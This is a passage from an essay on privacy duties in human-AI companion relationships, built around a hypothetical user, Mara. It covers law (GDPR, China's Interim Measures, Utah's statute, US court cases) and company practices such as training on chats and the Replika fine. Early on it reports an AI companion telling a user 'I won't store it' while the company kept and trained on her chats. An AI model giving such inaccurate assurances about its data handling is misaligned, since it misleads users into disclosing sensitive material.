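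For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults about how their romantic relationships with AI began, deepened and ended. All 17 became more open as they grew attached. Some treated the AI partner as a co-owner of their private information, with its own say over it. One woman posted intimate conversations online, then felt so guilty that she took them down and confessed to her AI partner, which replied that some things should stay between the two of them. During recruitment, some people asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined.

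Another woman wanted to send her AI partner a photograph but was worried about privacy. Its reply included "I won't store it", and she sent the picture. She also described finding a setting, "hidden away in a corner", that stopped the company from training on her chats, and she felt that she had been deceived all along. She had asked the character about storage, but only the company could give her a reliable answer.

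On some platforms, the user who wrote the character is a further party. One woman Ma and colleagues spoke to wrote a farewell story to give her relationship an ending after the creator of her AI partner sold the character. Participants still worried more about people they knew than about the company or a character's creator. Eleven of the 17 feared that their conversations would be exposed, especially to family, friends or colleagues, and seven raised concerns about what the platform did with their data.

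### How many people confide in chatbots

The available numbers come from surveys, which mostly cover chatbots in general. NL Times' *Quarter of young Dutch AI-users share more with chatbot than friends, family* (2026) reports on a survey by the Dutch current-affairs programme EenVandaag of about 1,100 members of its opinion panel aged 16 to 34. The finding is a little weaker than the headline, since 23% said they *sometimes* share more intimate details with a chatbot than with loved ones. Of those who use AI, 51% discuss personal matters with it. Nearly half disliked that chatbots remember what people tell them, but 67% were not very worried about what would happen to the information.

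Ipsos BVA carried out a larger survey for the French privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV, covering 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Fifty-one per cent found it easy to talk to one about mental health and personal issues, compared with 68% for friends and 37% for psychologists. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) adds that more than three in five users called AI a "life adviser" or a "confidant". Unfortunately, the figure combines the two, and people can take advice from a source without expecting it to keep their secrets.

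Only 7% of the Dutch respondents considered the chatbot a kind of friend, so many people must confide in one without thinking of it that way. Some may just value the lack of an audience. *From the 2026 survey* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) collects written answers from people who tell AI things they would not tell others, and one of them finds it easier to ask questions without feeling judged. One of the Dutch respondents called ChatGPT a "sort of talking diary". People do not normally think of writing in a diary as telling someone, so for this user there may have been no confidant at all, even though the company would still have what they wrote.

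### Three answers, tried on Mara

Mara would probably say that she told the character. Her request never to mention the drinking fits that answer, because she made it to the one who talks to her. But if the character is her confidant, the company is a third party, and the character's first act was to pass her secret on. The character doesn't decide what happens to the secret next either, because the company's other programs store and scan it. The character is also largely a set of instructions, which nobody can hold responsible.

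This might change if AI systems came to understand what people tell them. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) distinguish weak access, in which a system merely acquires personal information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. They leave open whether AI can have strong access. If it can, then someone has heard Mara, and it would be less odd to call the character a confidant. But the character would still have no control over the records, which the company could read and keep.

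The alternative is that Mara told the company. Meng (2024), in *From Interpersonal Privacy to Human-Technological Privacy*, supports this view by extending CPM, reasoning from 108 earlier articles rather than new data. Meng treats technology as a property of the actors who run it, not as an actor, and holds that legal ties replace social ones between people and technology. This gives Mara somebody to complain to. The company holds the secrets about the drinking and the pregnancy, and it runs the program that scans her last message.

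But the company seems like the wrong sort of confidant for what Mara said. She would not have typed "I'm drinking again" into a form on its website. In Petronio's terms, she spoke as if to a shareholder, someone she had judged worthy of knowing, while the company is closer to a stakeholder such as a bank. Treating the company as the confidant also tends to obscure her request about the drinking. If the companion asks whether she has had a drink today, the company has shown a customer her own data, and no outsider has learned anything. An institution that thinks about privacy only vertically may not notice that anything went wrong.

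The third possibility is that both are involved, in different roles. Register and colleagues describe AI agents as reducing privacy directly, by acquiring information through their human-like manner, and indirectly, by making it available to companies and other people. They explicitly set aside whether companies have privacy duties and whether AI systems are moral agents, so dividing the duties requires a further argument. Most plausibly, the character shapes what Mara can reasonably expect, and the company owes her that because it encouraged the expectation by building the character to invite secrets.

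On this view, Mara's request is a condition she has proposed to the company through the only channel it gave her for discussing such things. If the companion raises the drinking, the company has failed her even if no one else finds out. The company must also keep her drinking and her sister's pregnancy from outsiders, and it can't excuse itself by saying Mara was only chatting with a character. When she writes that she does not want to live, the company is responsible for both the character's reply and any decision to alert someone.

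The arrangement also explains how two seemingly conflicting accounts can both be true of the same product. Henriksen and colleagues found Replika users who were hurt because their companion had forgotten a name after an update, while Chiu and Foote describe an AI memory so persistent that users can hardly take anything back. The character's notes may vanish while the company's log survives, a split that isn't possible with a human confidant. Mara could therefore lose a friend who knew about her drinking while the company still has a record of it.

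Naming both the character and the company as parties is risky because the company could present itself as a friend when it wants her to talk and as a software supplier when she complains. It therefore matters that only one of them has any duties. Whether a court would hold the company to the character's words is a separate legal question.

### What the company can answer for

A sceptic may object that CPM doesn't apply to software, because it describes people who negotiate with each other and can be held to account, and software can do neither in any serious sense. The obvious answer is that the company can do both. Its managers can decide on rules, its engineers can build them into the product, and its staff can understand what Mara asked for. People expect other organisations, such as hospitals and banks, to keep confidences.

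I think that answer is right about who is responsible, but it passes over how little the company's position resembles a friend's.

The company can negotiate, but it offers Mara the same terms as everyone else, and she typed the one term she tried to set herself into a chat window. Memory controls come closest to negotiation. Ma and colleagues found that six of the 14 platforms they examined let users edit what the companion remembers. Such a control might let Mara remove the note about her drinking, but it would not necessarily let her keep the note and rule out drinking as a topic. She would ask for that from a friend who needs to know why she isn't coming to the pub.

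The user also has much more to lose than the company. Somebody who betrays a friend may lose the friend. If Mara stops confiding, she loses the companion she talks to most evenings, while the company loses at most one subscriber. One of Ma and colleagues' participants could delete his chat history only by deleting the character. Another said she would choose her AI partner "over privacy every single day". A company that knows its users feel this way has less reason to offer them better terms.

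Repair is harder still. A regulator can fine the company, and the company can correct the fault, without Mara ever knowing. Between friends, the person who broke the agreement explains why and then has to behave differently while the other watches. The companion can apologize within seconds of raising the drinking, perhaps movingly. But nobody gives anything up to make that apology, and unless someone at the company has changed the software, the companion may ask about the drinking again tomorrow.

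## Not passing it on: courts, police, leaks and other people's secrets

A friend who breaks Mara's confidence will probably do it by talking to a husband or a mutual friend. A company has little reason to gossip about her, so her secrets are more likely to leave it through a contract with another business, a court order or a badly secured server. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes four ways a chatbot conversation can get out: the provider reports a user to the police, the state demands the record, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or a breach exposes it. The features that make a chatbot useful, such as memory and logging, also make its records easy to search, demand and steal. A friend's memory of a conversation is vaguer, and nobody can copy it.

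### Sharing by choice

Article 16 of China's Interim Measures comes closest to a confidant's duty because it makes secrecy the default, as a friend's promise would. In the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a provider may not give users' interaction data to third parties unless a law provides otherwise or the "right holder" clearly consents. The rule covers everything a user says, so it protects Mara's complaints about her boss as well as what she says about her drinking.

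The exceptions are less clear. "Unless a law provides otherwise" leaves room for any kind of official demand. Latham & Watkins describe the consent as the user's, but City-Yuwa uses a term that the Measures do not define and that could include someone else with rights in the data. Both readings give the same answer for Mara's drinking, but perhaps not for her sister's pregnancy. A provider that breaks the rule gets a warning and an order to correct the problem before it faces a fine, unless the case is serious or another statute sets a penalty.

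The GDPR has no such default. Passing data on counts as processing, so a provider needs one of six legal grounds, and consent is only one of them. Another is the provider's own "legitimate interests", if the user's interests don't override them. Article 9 also forbids processing health data without a further justification, such as explicit consent. What Mara said about her drinking is therefore better protected than what she said about her quarrel with her boss, even if she would mind much more if people heard about the quarrel. The GDPR protects information according to its category, while Petronio's theory starts from how vulnerable a disclosure makes the speaker feel.

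Companies that process data on the provider's behalf do not count as third parties under the GDPR. If a provider rents its language model, it can send the model's owner everything Mara types, under a contract that limits what the owner may do with it, and it needs no separate consent from her. A friend who hired someone to help write replies would be expected to explain why. The provider must at least tell Mara which recipients, or which categories of recipient, get her data. If she asks, she is normally entitled to the recipients' names, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about the Austrian postal service. Companion providers have not always given even the general notice. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) recounts how Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in May 2025, partly because it had not clearly told users who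 received their data.

Utah's wording is the strictest. *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chapter of the Utah Code, bars the supplier of a mental-health chatbot from selling or sharing a user's identifiable health information or anything the user tells the bot ("user input"). The chapter makes three exceptions. A healthcare provider may request information with the user's consent, the user may have it sent to a health plan, and the supplier may share what a contractor needs to make the chatbot work. In the last case, both companies must follow the federal privacy and security rules for medical records.

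All three exceptions mention only health information. Read literally, the law lets a supplier send "I'm drinking again" to the contractor that runs its model, but not "my boss is stealing from the till", even if the user consents. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, since both sentences go through the same system, and a court might read the exceptions more broadly.

The law may not cover Mara's companion anyway, because it applies only to mental-health chatbots. These are chatbots that hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. A companion sold purely as a friend probably falls outside this definition, but one advertised as good for anxiety could meet it. If Mara's companion is covered, the state's Division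 of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but the chapter gives Mara no right to sue.

### What a court can order

American courts can also order a friend to testify about what Mara told them, even if the friend promised secrecy, because no general privilege protects conversations between friends. But the friend may remember little, and Mara's opponent would first have to find out about the conversation. The provider's log has her exact words and the time she typed them.

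The New York Times case against OpenAI shows how many people one lawsuit can affect. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their work. In December 2025, Christakis reports, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers twenty million ChatGPT conversations, and within three months the plaintiffs were demanding another 108 million. Nearly all came from people with no connection to the dispute. The conversations were de-identified, which lowers the risk, but a detailed enough story can identify someone without a name. OpenAI had opposed the demand, but because it had the records, a court could make it produce them.

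Ordinary disputes are a more likely threat to Mara. If she were fighting for custody of a child, the other parent's lawyer could ask for her messages about drinking, probably from Mara herself, since she can scroll back through them. TechSpot's *ChatGPT conversations could end up in court* describes a tyre salesman in Michigan whose former employer accused him of taking its customers. He had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could recover deleted Yahoo emails, including by subpoena. The employer used the exchange to argue that he had tried to hide evidence, and the judge ordered him to pay legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* notes that courts require such records to be relevant, and that other considerations can outweigh their value.

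If Mara lives in Dublin, the GDPR adds another obstacle. Under Article 48, an American court's order does not by itself justify sending her data abroad unless an international agreement supports it. But the article leaves other grounds for a transfer open, including that it is necessary for legal claims.

### Heppner and Warner

On 10 February 2026, judges in New York and Michigan appeared to reach opposite conclusions about people who had used chatbots to prepare for litigation. The New York case involved Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to outline a defence. FBI agents with a search warrant seized about thirty-one documents recording the chats. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and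 their lawyers, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff rejected both claims. The privilege claim failed because Claude is not a lawyer and because Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. The privacy policy let Anthropic collect chats, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Judge Rakoff added that another judge, in the OpenAI copyright case, had recently found that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. If his lawyer had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent.

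Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco in Michigan without a lawyer, and the company wanted to see how she had used AI. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint Does AI Use Waive Work Product Privilege* (2026), he reasoned that people lose work-product protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to get it to one, and Warner had done neither. Patti called generative AI programs "tools, not persons" and, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, warned that the opposite rule "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

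The conflict is narrower than it looks. A client who tells an outsider what they and their lawyer discussed usually loses attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection can survive the same disclosure. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. Warner, unlike Heppner, was also acting as her own lawyer. In March, a magistrate judge in Colorado relied on that difference in *Morgan v. V2X*, describing such a litigant as "simultaneously the party and the advocate" (quoted in EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision*, 2026). Kirkland & Ellis (2026) report that, despite the protection, the litigant had to reveal which AI tool he used.

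None of these rulings would protect Mara's messages, because she wasn't preparing for a lawsuit. But Rakoff and Patti disagree about whom a person tells when typing to a chatbot. Rakoff treats it as telling a company, while Patti treats it as closer to using a word processor, so the user has told nobody. Neither judge treats it as telling the character.

### Warrants

Whether the police need a warrant to read chats is separate from whether the chats are privileged. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that they do need one, because users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they type to a chatbot, just as they do in a draft email. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law on when communications companies may reveal what customers write. For more than twenty years, courts have treated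 messages between a user and a website's server as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end, so it would be odd to treat messages to a chatbot differently.

Police need evidence of a crime and a judge's approval to get a warrant, so requiring one would protect Mara from a curious officer. It would not help her much if the police suspected that she had caused a crash while drunk. Police can also use a reverse warrant to identify everyone who typed something, as when they ask Google who searched for a certain street address. Stanford CIS (2025) discusses a narrower warrant, which asked OpenAI to identify the account that had entered a particular prompt and received two particular long replies. That request was narrow because the police already had good reason to link the user to websites carrying child sexual abuse material. If investigators instead asked a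 companion company for every user who had mentioned driving after drinking, they would get a list of people who had told their companion in confidence.

Christakis adds that a single demand can reveal much more when a companion has memory, because the provider holds a profile built up over months instead of just a transcript. An officer investigating one night's drinking might also receive the note about the sister's pregnancy. Deleting messages may not help, since investigators can ask a provider to preserve records that it would otherwise erase.

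A confidant's duty continues even when they are forced to speak. A good friend called as a witness would answer only what was asked, and would tell Mara about it if allowed. A provider can similarly challenge demands that are too broad, hand over only what the order covers, and notify the user unless the law forbids it.

### The argument over an AI privilege

An evidentiary privilege for chatbot conversations would go further by keeping them out of court. Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn't His Lawyer So Much As It's Evidence* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for conversations with AI to get the same privacy as conversations with a therapist. One argument for this is fairness. The Nation (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of respondents called cost a leading barrier to mental-health care. Someone who can't afford a therapist may tell an app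 the same things a therapy patient says under privilege, and then hear them read out in court.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, a November 2025 essay cited in Rakoff's ruling, Robbins finds that every recognised privilege has four elements, all missing from conversations with chatbots. There must be a trusting human relationship. The person who hears the secret must have an enforceable duty to keep it. The speaker must be communicating for the purpose the privilege protects, such as getting legal advice. And the public must gain enough from the secrecy to justify the loss of evidence. Robbins compares a chatbot to a calculator, which can do an accountant's sums but which nobody thinks should have a privilege, and points out that private diaries are not privileged either.

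A legislature could supply the missing duty by imposing on companion companies the kind of obligation that therapists have. The problem of purpose is a more serious objection. Mara talks about her drinking, a television series and her rent in one sitting, and a court would have to sort the protected messages from the rest. Robbins thinks this is unworkable across billions of conversations, and expects people to route ordinary business through a chatbot to hide it.

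On the public benefit, Robbins notes that users already disclose sensitive things without a privilege, so adding one might not make them much more candid. The surveys of young people who confide in chatbots are consistent with this. But few users probably know how little legal protection they have, according to Tech Policy Press. If so, they may be candid partly because they think they have more protection than they do, and could become less candid as more chats appear in court. Nobody seems to have tested this.

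Robbins also worries that a privilege would mostly protect the companies. Above the Law mentions a family suing OpenAI over a child's suicide, and such cases depend on the chats. A privilege that belonged to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, would partly address this worry, because the family could presumably waive it. But it would not help a regulator who needed thousands of users' conversations to find out whether a companion was dangerous.

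As an alternative, Robbins proposes statutory confidentiality, which would limit what providers collect, keep and use, require independent audits, and allow access only under a judge's supervision. Judges can already order redactions, restrict who sees a document, or read it privately before deciding whether to admit it. This seems to fit Mara's case better. Her friend has no privilege either. She expects discretion from her friend, and a judge could approximate that by admitting three relevant messages and keeping out several months of others.

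The surest protection is for the company to have nothing readable to hand over. According to Christakis, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode on 13 May 2026 that processes chats with Meta AI inside hardware the company cannot see into. A companion built this way would also need to store its memories where the company couldn't read them. The company would then be unable to step in when Mara wrote that she did not want to live.

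### Leaks and repair

In October 2024 the companion platform Muah.ai revealed that a hacker had stolen a database of its users' conversations. Many were sexually explicit, and Browning reports that the stolen prompts were linked to email addresses, many of which apparently contained users' real names. A year later the news site Cybernews found that two other apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had exposed more than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users because a server that passed data between parts of the system was open to the internet, with no password or other access control. The exposed data did not include names or email addresses, but did include IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with data from earlier leaks.

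Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a provider that discovers such a breach must notify the data-protection authority without undue delay and, if feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the provider to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, as it surely would be for messages like Mara's. The notice must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what the company is doing about it, and whom to contact. The company need not write to Mara if the data were properly encrypted, if it has since removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case it must publish an announcement instead, so Mara could learn of the breach from the news.

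A friend who had let the secret slip would also start by admitting it and explaining what happened. Mara would then ask who knows, which the company doesn't have to include in its notice even if it could. She might want an apology, or new terms, such as a promise that the friend won't write anything down in future. Articles 33 and 34 don't require the company to apologise or to ask Mara what she wants. Christakis calls breach notification necessary but observes that it doesn't address how much sensitive data a company keeps. Keeping less might be the repair Mara finds most convincing.

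The two articles also apply only to breaches of security. If the provider deliberately gives Mara's messages to a business partner, it may break other parts of the GDPR, but Article 34 doesn't require it to tell her. The articles don't apply if the companion asks about her drinking either, because nothing has leaked. In Petronio's theory, both acts would cause turbulence and call for repair.

The law offers financial compensation, which friendship generally doesn't. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a violation, including distress, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear of misuse after a data breach can count as harm. Mara would have to prove she suffered harm, which may mean discussing her drinking in court.

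Users' own precautions can make it harder to help them after a leak. Some of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed gave false names or set up separate email accounts. That protects them if the data leak, but they may never see a notice sent to an address they no longer check.

### The sister's secret

Mara is a confidant too, and she passed on her sister's secret. Whether she broke a confidence depends partly on what her sister would have allowed. Confidences often have an unspoken exception for partners, as Terri assumed when she told Josh about Sydney's winnings. Mara might also say she thought of the companion as a sort of diary. She probably did less wrong than if she had told a neighbour, because she didn't know she was creating a record, but her sister is still exposed.

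The company's duty to the sister is less clear than its duty to Mara, because it encouraged Mara to confide but never dealt with her sister. Yet if Mara had told a human friend about the pregnancy, most people would expect that friend to keep quiet for the sister's sake as well, even if they had never met her. The friend knows whose secret it is and can guess that she wants it kept. A company that designs a companion to ask about users' families can expect to receive secrets like this one.

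The GDPR gives the sister rights if the company can identify her, even indirectly, and storing "Mara's sister" next to Mara's account details may well be enough. The exemption for purely personal activities covers Mara's private chats but not the company's storage of them. The pregnancy is health data, and Mara cannot give explicit consent on her sister's behalf. On a strict reading, the company may have no lawful basis for keeping the note. An email service also stores many such remarks, but the companion's software selected this one as worth remembering.

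The sister can ask the company what data it holds about her, object to its use of the data, ask it to delete them, or complain to a data-protection authority. But she can only do this if she knows the record exists. Article 14 would normally require the company to tell her within a month that it has her data. It makes an exception where that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the company probably has no address for her. If the company did write to her, the letter would reveal that Mara uses a companion and had talked to it about her.

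Suppose the sister suspects something and writes to the company anyway. Its records may not contain her name, so the company would need to know whose sister she is to find the note. Confirming that it has the note would reveal something about Mara, and under the GDPR, companies must protect other people's rights when they hand over copies of data. If the company deletes the whole conversation, Mara also loses what she said that evening about her drinking. Deleting only the note in the memory store and the sentence about the pregnancy would be fairer to both of them, provided the software can find every copy.

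Her legal options are weaker elsewhere. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell larger businesses to delete personal information, but only information the business collected *from* them, and this came from Mara. If the companion counted as a mental-health chatbot, Utah's ban on sharing would cover the information about the pregnancy, because the ban protects everything Mara typed. But only the state can enforce it.

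China's Measures might protect Mara's sister the most. Article 8 forbids providers to generate content that draws out private information, which could apply to a companion that pressed Mara for details about her family. Article 21 requires a complaints channel for the public as well as for users. If "right holder" in Article 16 includes the person whom the information is about, the company would need the sister's consent before it shared news of her pregnancy, even if Mara agreed. That would make sense to a human confidant, because Mara can let a friend talk about her own drinking but not about her sister's pregnancy.

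## Not using it for one's own ends: training, staff review and advertising

A company can exploit Mara's drinking without anyone outside the company learning of it, just as a friend can wait for an evening when she is low to ask her for a loan without telling anyone her secret. Using a secret for one's own ends doesn't add to the people who know it, as passing it on does. The wrong is in what someone who already knows the secret does with it. The duty depends on the purpose for which the owner confided the secret.

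Mara confided because she wanted companionship and someone to listen. Storing her message so that the companion can answer sensibly tomorrow fits that purpose. Using the message to train next year's model or choose an advertisement serves the company, even if Mara also benefits.

The two duties sometimes overlap. If a provider lets a clinic advertise to users who mention alcohol, and Mara clicks on the advertisement, the clinic can infer that she mentioned it, even though the provider never said so. Training can also disclose what users wrote, because models memorise some of the text they learn from. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis cites researchers at Stanford and Yale who got leading models to reproduce thousands of words of their training data. But a model is much less likely to repeat one sentence about drinking than a famous novel that appeared hundreds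 of times in its training data, so the provider's use of what Mara said is probably a bigger worry for her than disclosure through training.

### Is the employee who reads the log an outsider?

Someone at the company may read Mara's message to check a safety alert or to grade the companion's replies. If her confidant is the character, that person is an outsider, and the company has passed her secret on. If her confidant is the company, that person is part of it, so no outsider has learned her secret. The second view matches the GDPR, whose definition of a third party excludes people who handle data under the company's direct authority.

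If the company owes the duties but the character shapes what Mara can expect, the employee is less of an outsider than Mara's mother would be. But the company still can't treat all its employees as the friend she was talking to. The patient whose hospital unit discussed her test results had a similar complaint, although only the unit's staff were present.

The employee's reason for reading matters. Someone who checks how the companion answered when Mara wrote that she did not want to live is doing it at least partly for her, but someone who grades two hundred chats to make the next model sound warmer is using her material for the company's work. The same employee may do both, and users can seldom tell which is happening. Christakis recommends that providers list safety work, product analytics and training separately, each with its own control, instead of calling all of it "improvement".

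### Purpose, lawful basis and consent

Article 5 of the GDPR comes close to the confidant's duty with a rule called purpose limitation. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. But the company writes down the purposes itself before it starts collecting, whereas a confidant is bound by the purpose the owner had in mind. If the privacy policy lists model training from the beginning, training is one of the original purposes. If Mara's friend were a novelist and told her when they met that anything she heard might end up in a novel, Mara would probably avoid confiding in her, even though the friend had been open about it.

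The rule is stricter when a company thinks of a new use later. Under Article 6(4), it must consider how the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are, and the context in which it collected them, among other things. The recital that explains this test refers to people's reasonable expectations based on their relationship with the company, which is about as close as the GDPR comes to Petronio's account. A provider that promised Mara a friend and two years later began using her chats to sell advertising would have trouble passing this test.

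Every purpose also needs a lawful basis, one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. Contract covers what a company has to do to provide the service, such as generating a reply. Legitimate interests covers things the company wants for itself, if they pass a three-step test: the interest must be lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and Mara's interests must not outweigh it. The company does the weighing. It must tell Mara that it relies on this ground, but it doesn't have to ask her first. She can object afterwards, and if the purpose is direct marketing, the company has to stop. A friend who wanted to use Mara's story in a talk about addiction would ask her, rather than decide privately that giving a good talk outweighed Mara's interest in staying out of it.

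Neither ground is enough for data on health or sex life, which Article 9 usually lets a companion company process only with explicit consent. Mara has to know what she is agreeing to, agree freely and for a specific purpose, and be able to withdraw as easily as she agreed. This is the closest of the three rules to friendship, because a friend would ask too. But if Mara ticks a box that lets the company match advertisements to her drinking, the company has met Article 9's condition, whereas a good friend might refuse to make money from her drinking even with her permission. Such restraint is part of a duty of loyalty, which data-protection law doesn't impose.

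China's Interim Measures are more definite about training and require a provider to get the user's separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from chats. In Chinese data law, "separate" means the company asks about this use on its own, so agreeing to the terms of service does not count. The country's Personal Information Protection Law defines information as sensitive if a leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property, and gives health as an example. That definition is closer to Petronio's theory than the GDPR's fixed list is. It clearly covers Mara's drinking and might sometimes cover what she says about her boss.

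### The Replika decision

On 10 April 2025, Italy's data-protection authority decided its case against Luka over Replika. The decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarises Luka's letters at length, including how the company justified its use of chats when the regulator asked.

The authority had read press reports about the app, and on 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka blocked Replika there. In June the authority suspended the order on several conditions, including an age check and a new privacy policy. It opened formal proceedings in February 2024, and Luka did not reply to them.

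In its 2023 letters, Luka described two uses of chats. "Chatbot Interaction" meant using a person's messages to answer that person, and its legal basis was contract. "Model Development" meant improving the language model, and its legal basis was legitimate interests. Luka collected users' reactions to replies (such as "love" or "meaningless"), their ratings of how happy a conversation had left them, and snippets of the surrounding text for context. Luka wrote that it removed names and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets, and that it therefore used no personal data for model development. But taking a snippet from Mara's chat and removing identifiers from it is already processing her personal data, even if the final snippet doesn't identify her.

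Luka went further on sensitive data, telling the authority that it collected none because users shared it spontaneously, and that this sharing amounted to explicit consent. By that reasoning, Mara agreed to the company's use of information about her drinking when she mentioned it. No one would accept this from a friend, because telling someone a secret creates the confidant's duty and can hardly also waive it.

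Garante privacy found infringements of three kinds, all as of 2 February 2023:

- Luka had not identified a lawful basis for each thing it did with users' data (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6). In its policy it had written only that it processed data when the service required it, when users consented, or when the law "otherwise authorized" it. It gave no basis at all for developing the model. An impact assessment that Luka sent later did give one, but the document had no date and skipped the three-step test.
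- The privacy policy was inadequate (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13). It was only in English, did not separate the two purposes, and gave no storage period.
- Luka had no way of checking users' ages, although it excluded minors (Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1)).

For Mara, the more important questions are still open. The authority left it to a separate investigation to decide whether contract and legitimate interests were good grounds for what Luka did. Its list of infringements also omits Article 9, which the 2023 emergency order had raised, so it did not answer Luka's argument about consent. A company must choose its reasons in advance and tell users what they are, but the decision does not settle whether improving a model is a good enough reason to use what someone has told it in confidence.

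The published decision omits the €5 million fine, but Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May, confirms it. The release also lists "confidant" first among the roles a user can assign to Replika. Luka had thirty days to correct its policy and age checks. Luka has appealed, and no outcome seems to be public.

The appeal may be decided on jurisdiction rather than privacy. In March 2026 Tribunale di Roma (2026), the ordinary court in Rome, annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had gained a recognised establishment in Ireland during the Italian case, and the court held that the Italian authority should have transferred the case. The court did not rule on the alleged violations, according to PPC Land's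 *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Luka had also claimed an establishment, in the Netherlands, but Garante privacy found no evidence of one. Luka had not named the Dutch company, and its own terms described it as operating in San Francisco. If Luka can prove that the establishment existed in time, it might escape the fine without any court considering how it used people's chats.

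Enforcement can be measured by changes in companies' practice as well as by fines. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. Luka had also changed its policy by February 2024 to give a lawful basis for each use of data, which is all the first finding required.

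### Five general chatbots

Part 1 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* compares what the makers of general assistants do with people's chats. Christakis read the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. These sources can show what the companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

All five train on consumers' chats by default. King and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found the same practice at six American developers. Anthropic was the last to change. It used to train on chats only if users turned the setting on, but since September 2025 it has trained on them unless users turn it off, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

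Christakis found that Gemini users who opt out of training generally lose their saved chats. At least two other providers treat a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out, and give no warning. If Mara gave a thumbs-up to a kind reply about her drinking, these providers could use everything she had written that evening. At another provider, agreeing to training extends storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the conversation.

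Staff at all five companies may read conversations. Only Google warns people of this prominently in the chat interface, where it tells them not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Reviewed chats can remain stored for up to three years after the user deletes them.

Advertising was the newest use. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free tier and its paid Go tier. Personalisation was on by default, and if memory was also on, OpenAI used past chats and stored memories to choose the advertisements. At the time, Anthropic and Google presented their chatbots as free of advertising.

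These defaults are far from what people find acceptable. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, and 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and wellbeing, with no training or advertising, a separate memory, short retention, and human access only in exceptional cases. It would rely partly on hardware that prevents the provider from reading the chats. The idea suits an assistant, since someone can open the sealed mode to ask about a symptom and leave it to fix a spreadsheet. But Mara doesn't separate her evening conversations by subject, so a companion's sealed mode would probably have to cover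 everything.

### What companion companies allow themselves

Luka's current policy for Replika is much more careful than the one the Italians examined, but it still infers consent from what users do. In Replika's *Privacy Policy*, Luka tells users not to share health information or other sensitive data, but acknowledges that conversations with a companion may lead them to do so. Where the law requires explicit consent, users give it "by continuing to provide sensitive information" after seeing the notice. Mozilla Foundation's *Warning* reproduces an earlier clause under which consent did not even depend on a notice.

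It is hard to see how this meets Article 9. Explicit consent means expressly agreeing, but Luka infers agreement from Mara's continued typing. The instruction is also odd for a product whose website asks new users what has been on their mind lately. Christakis argues more generally that telling people not to share sensitive things, while the design invites them to, risks shifting the company's responsibility onto them. He draws on a report by a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities.

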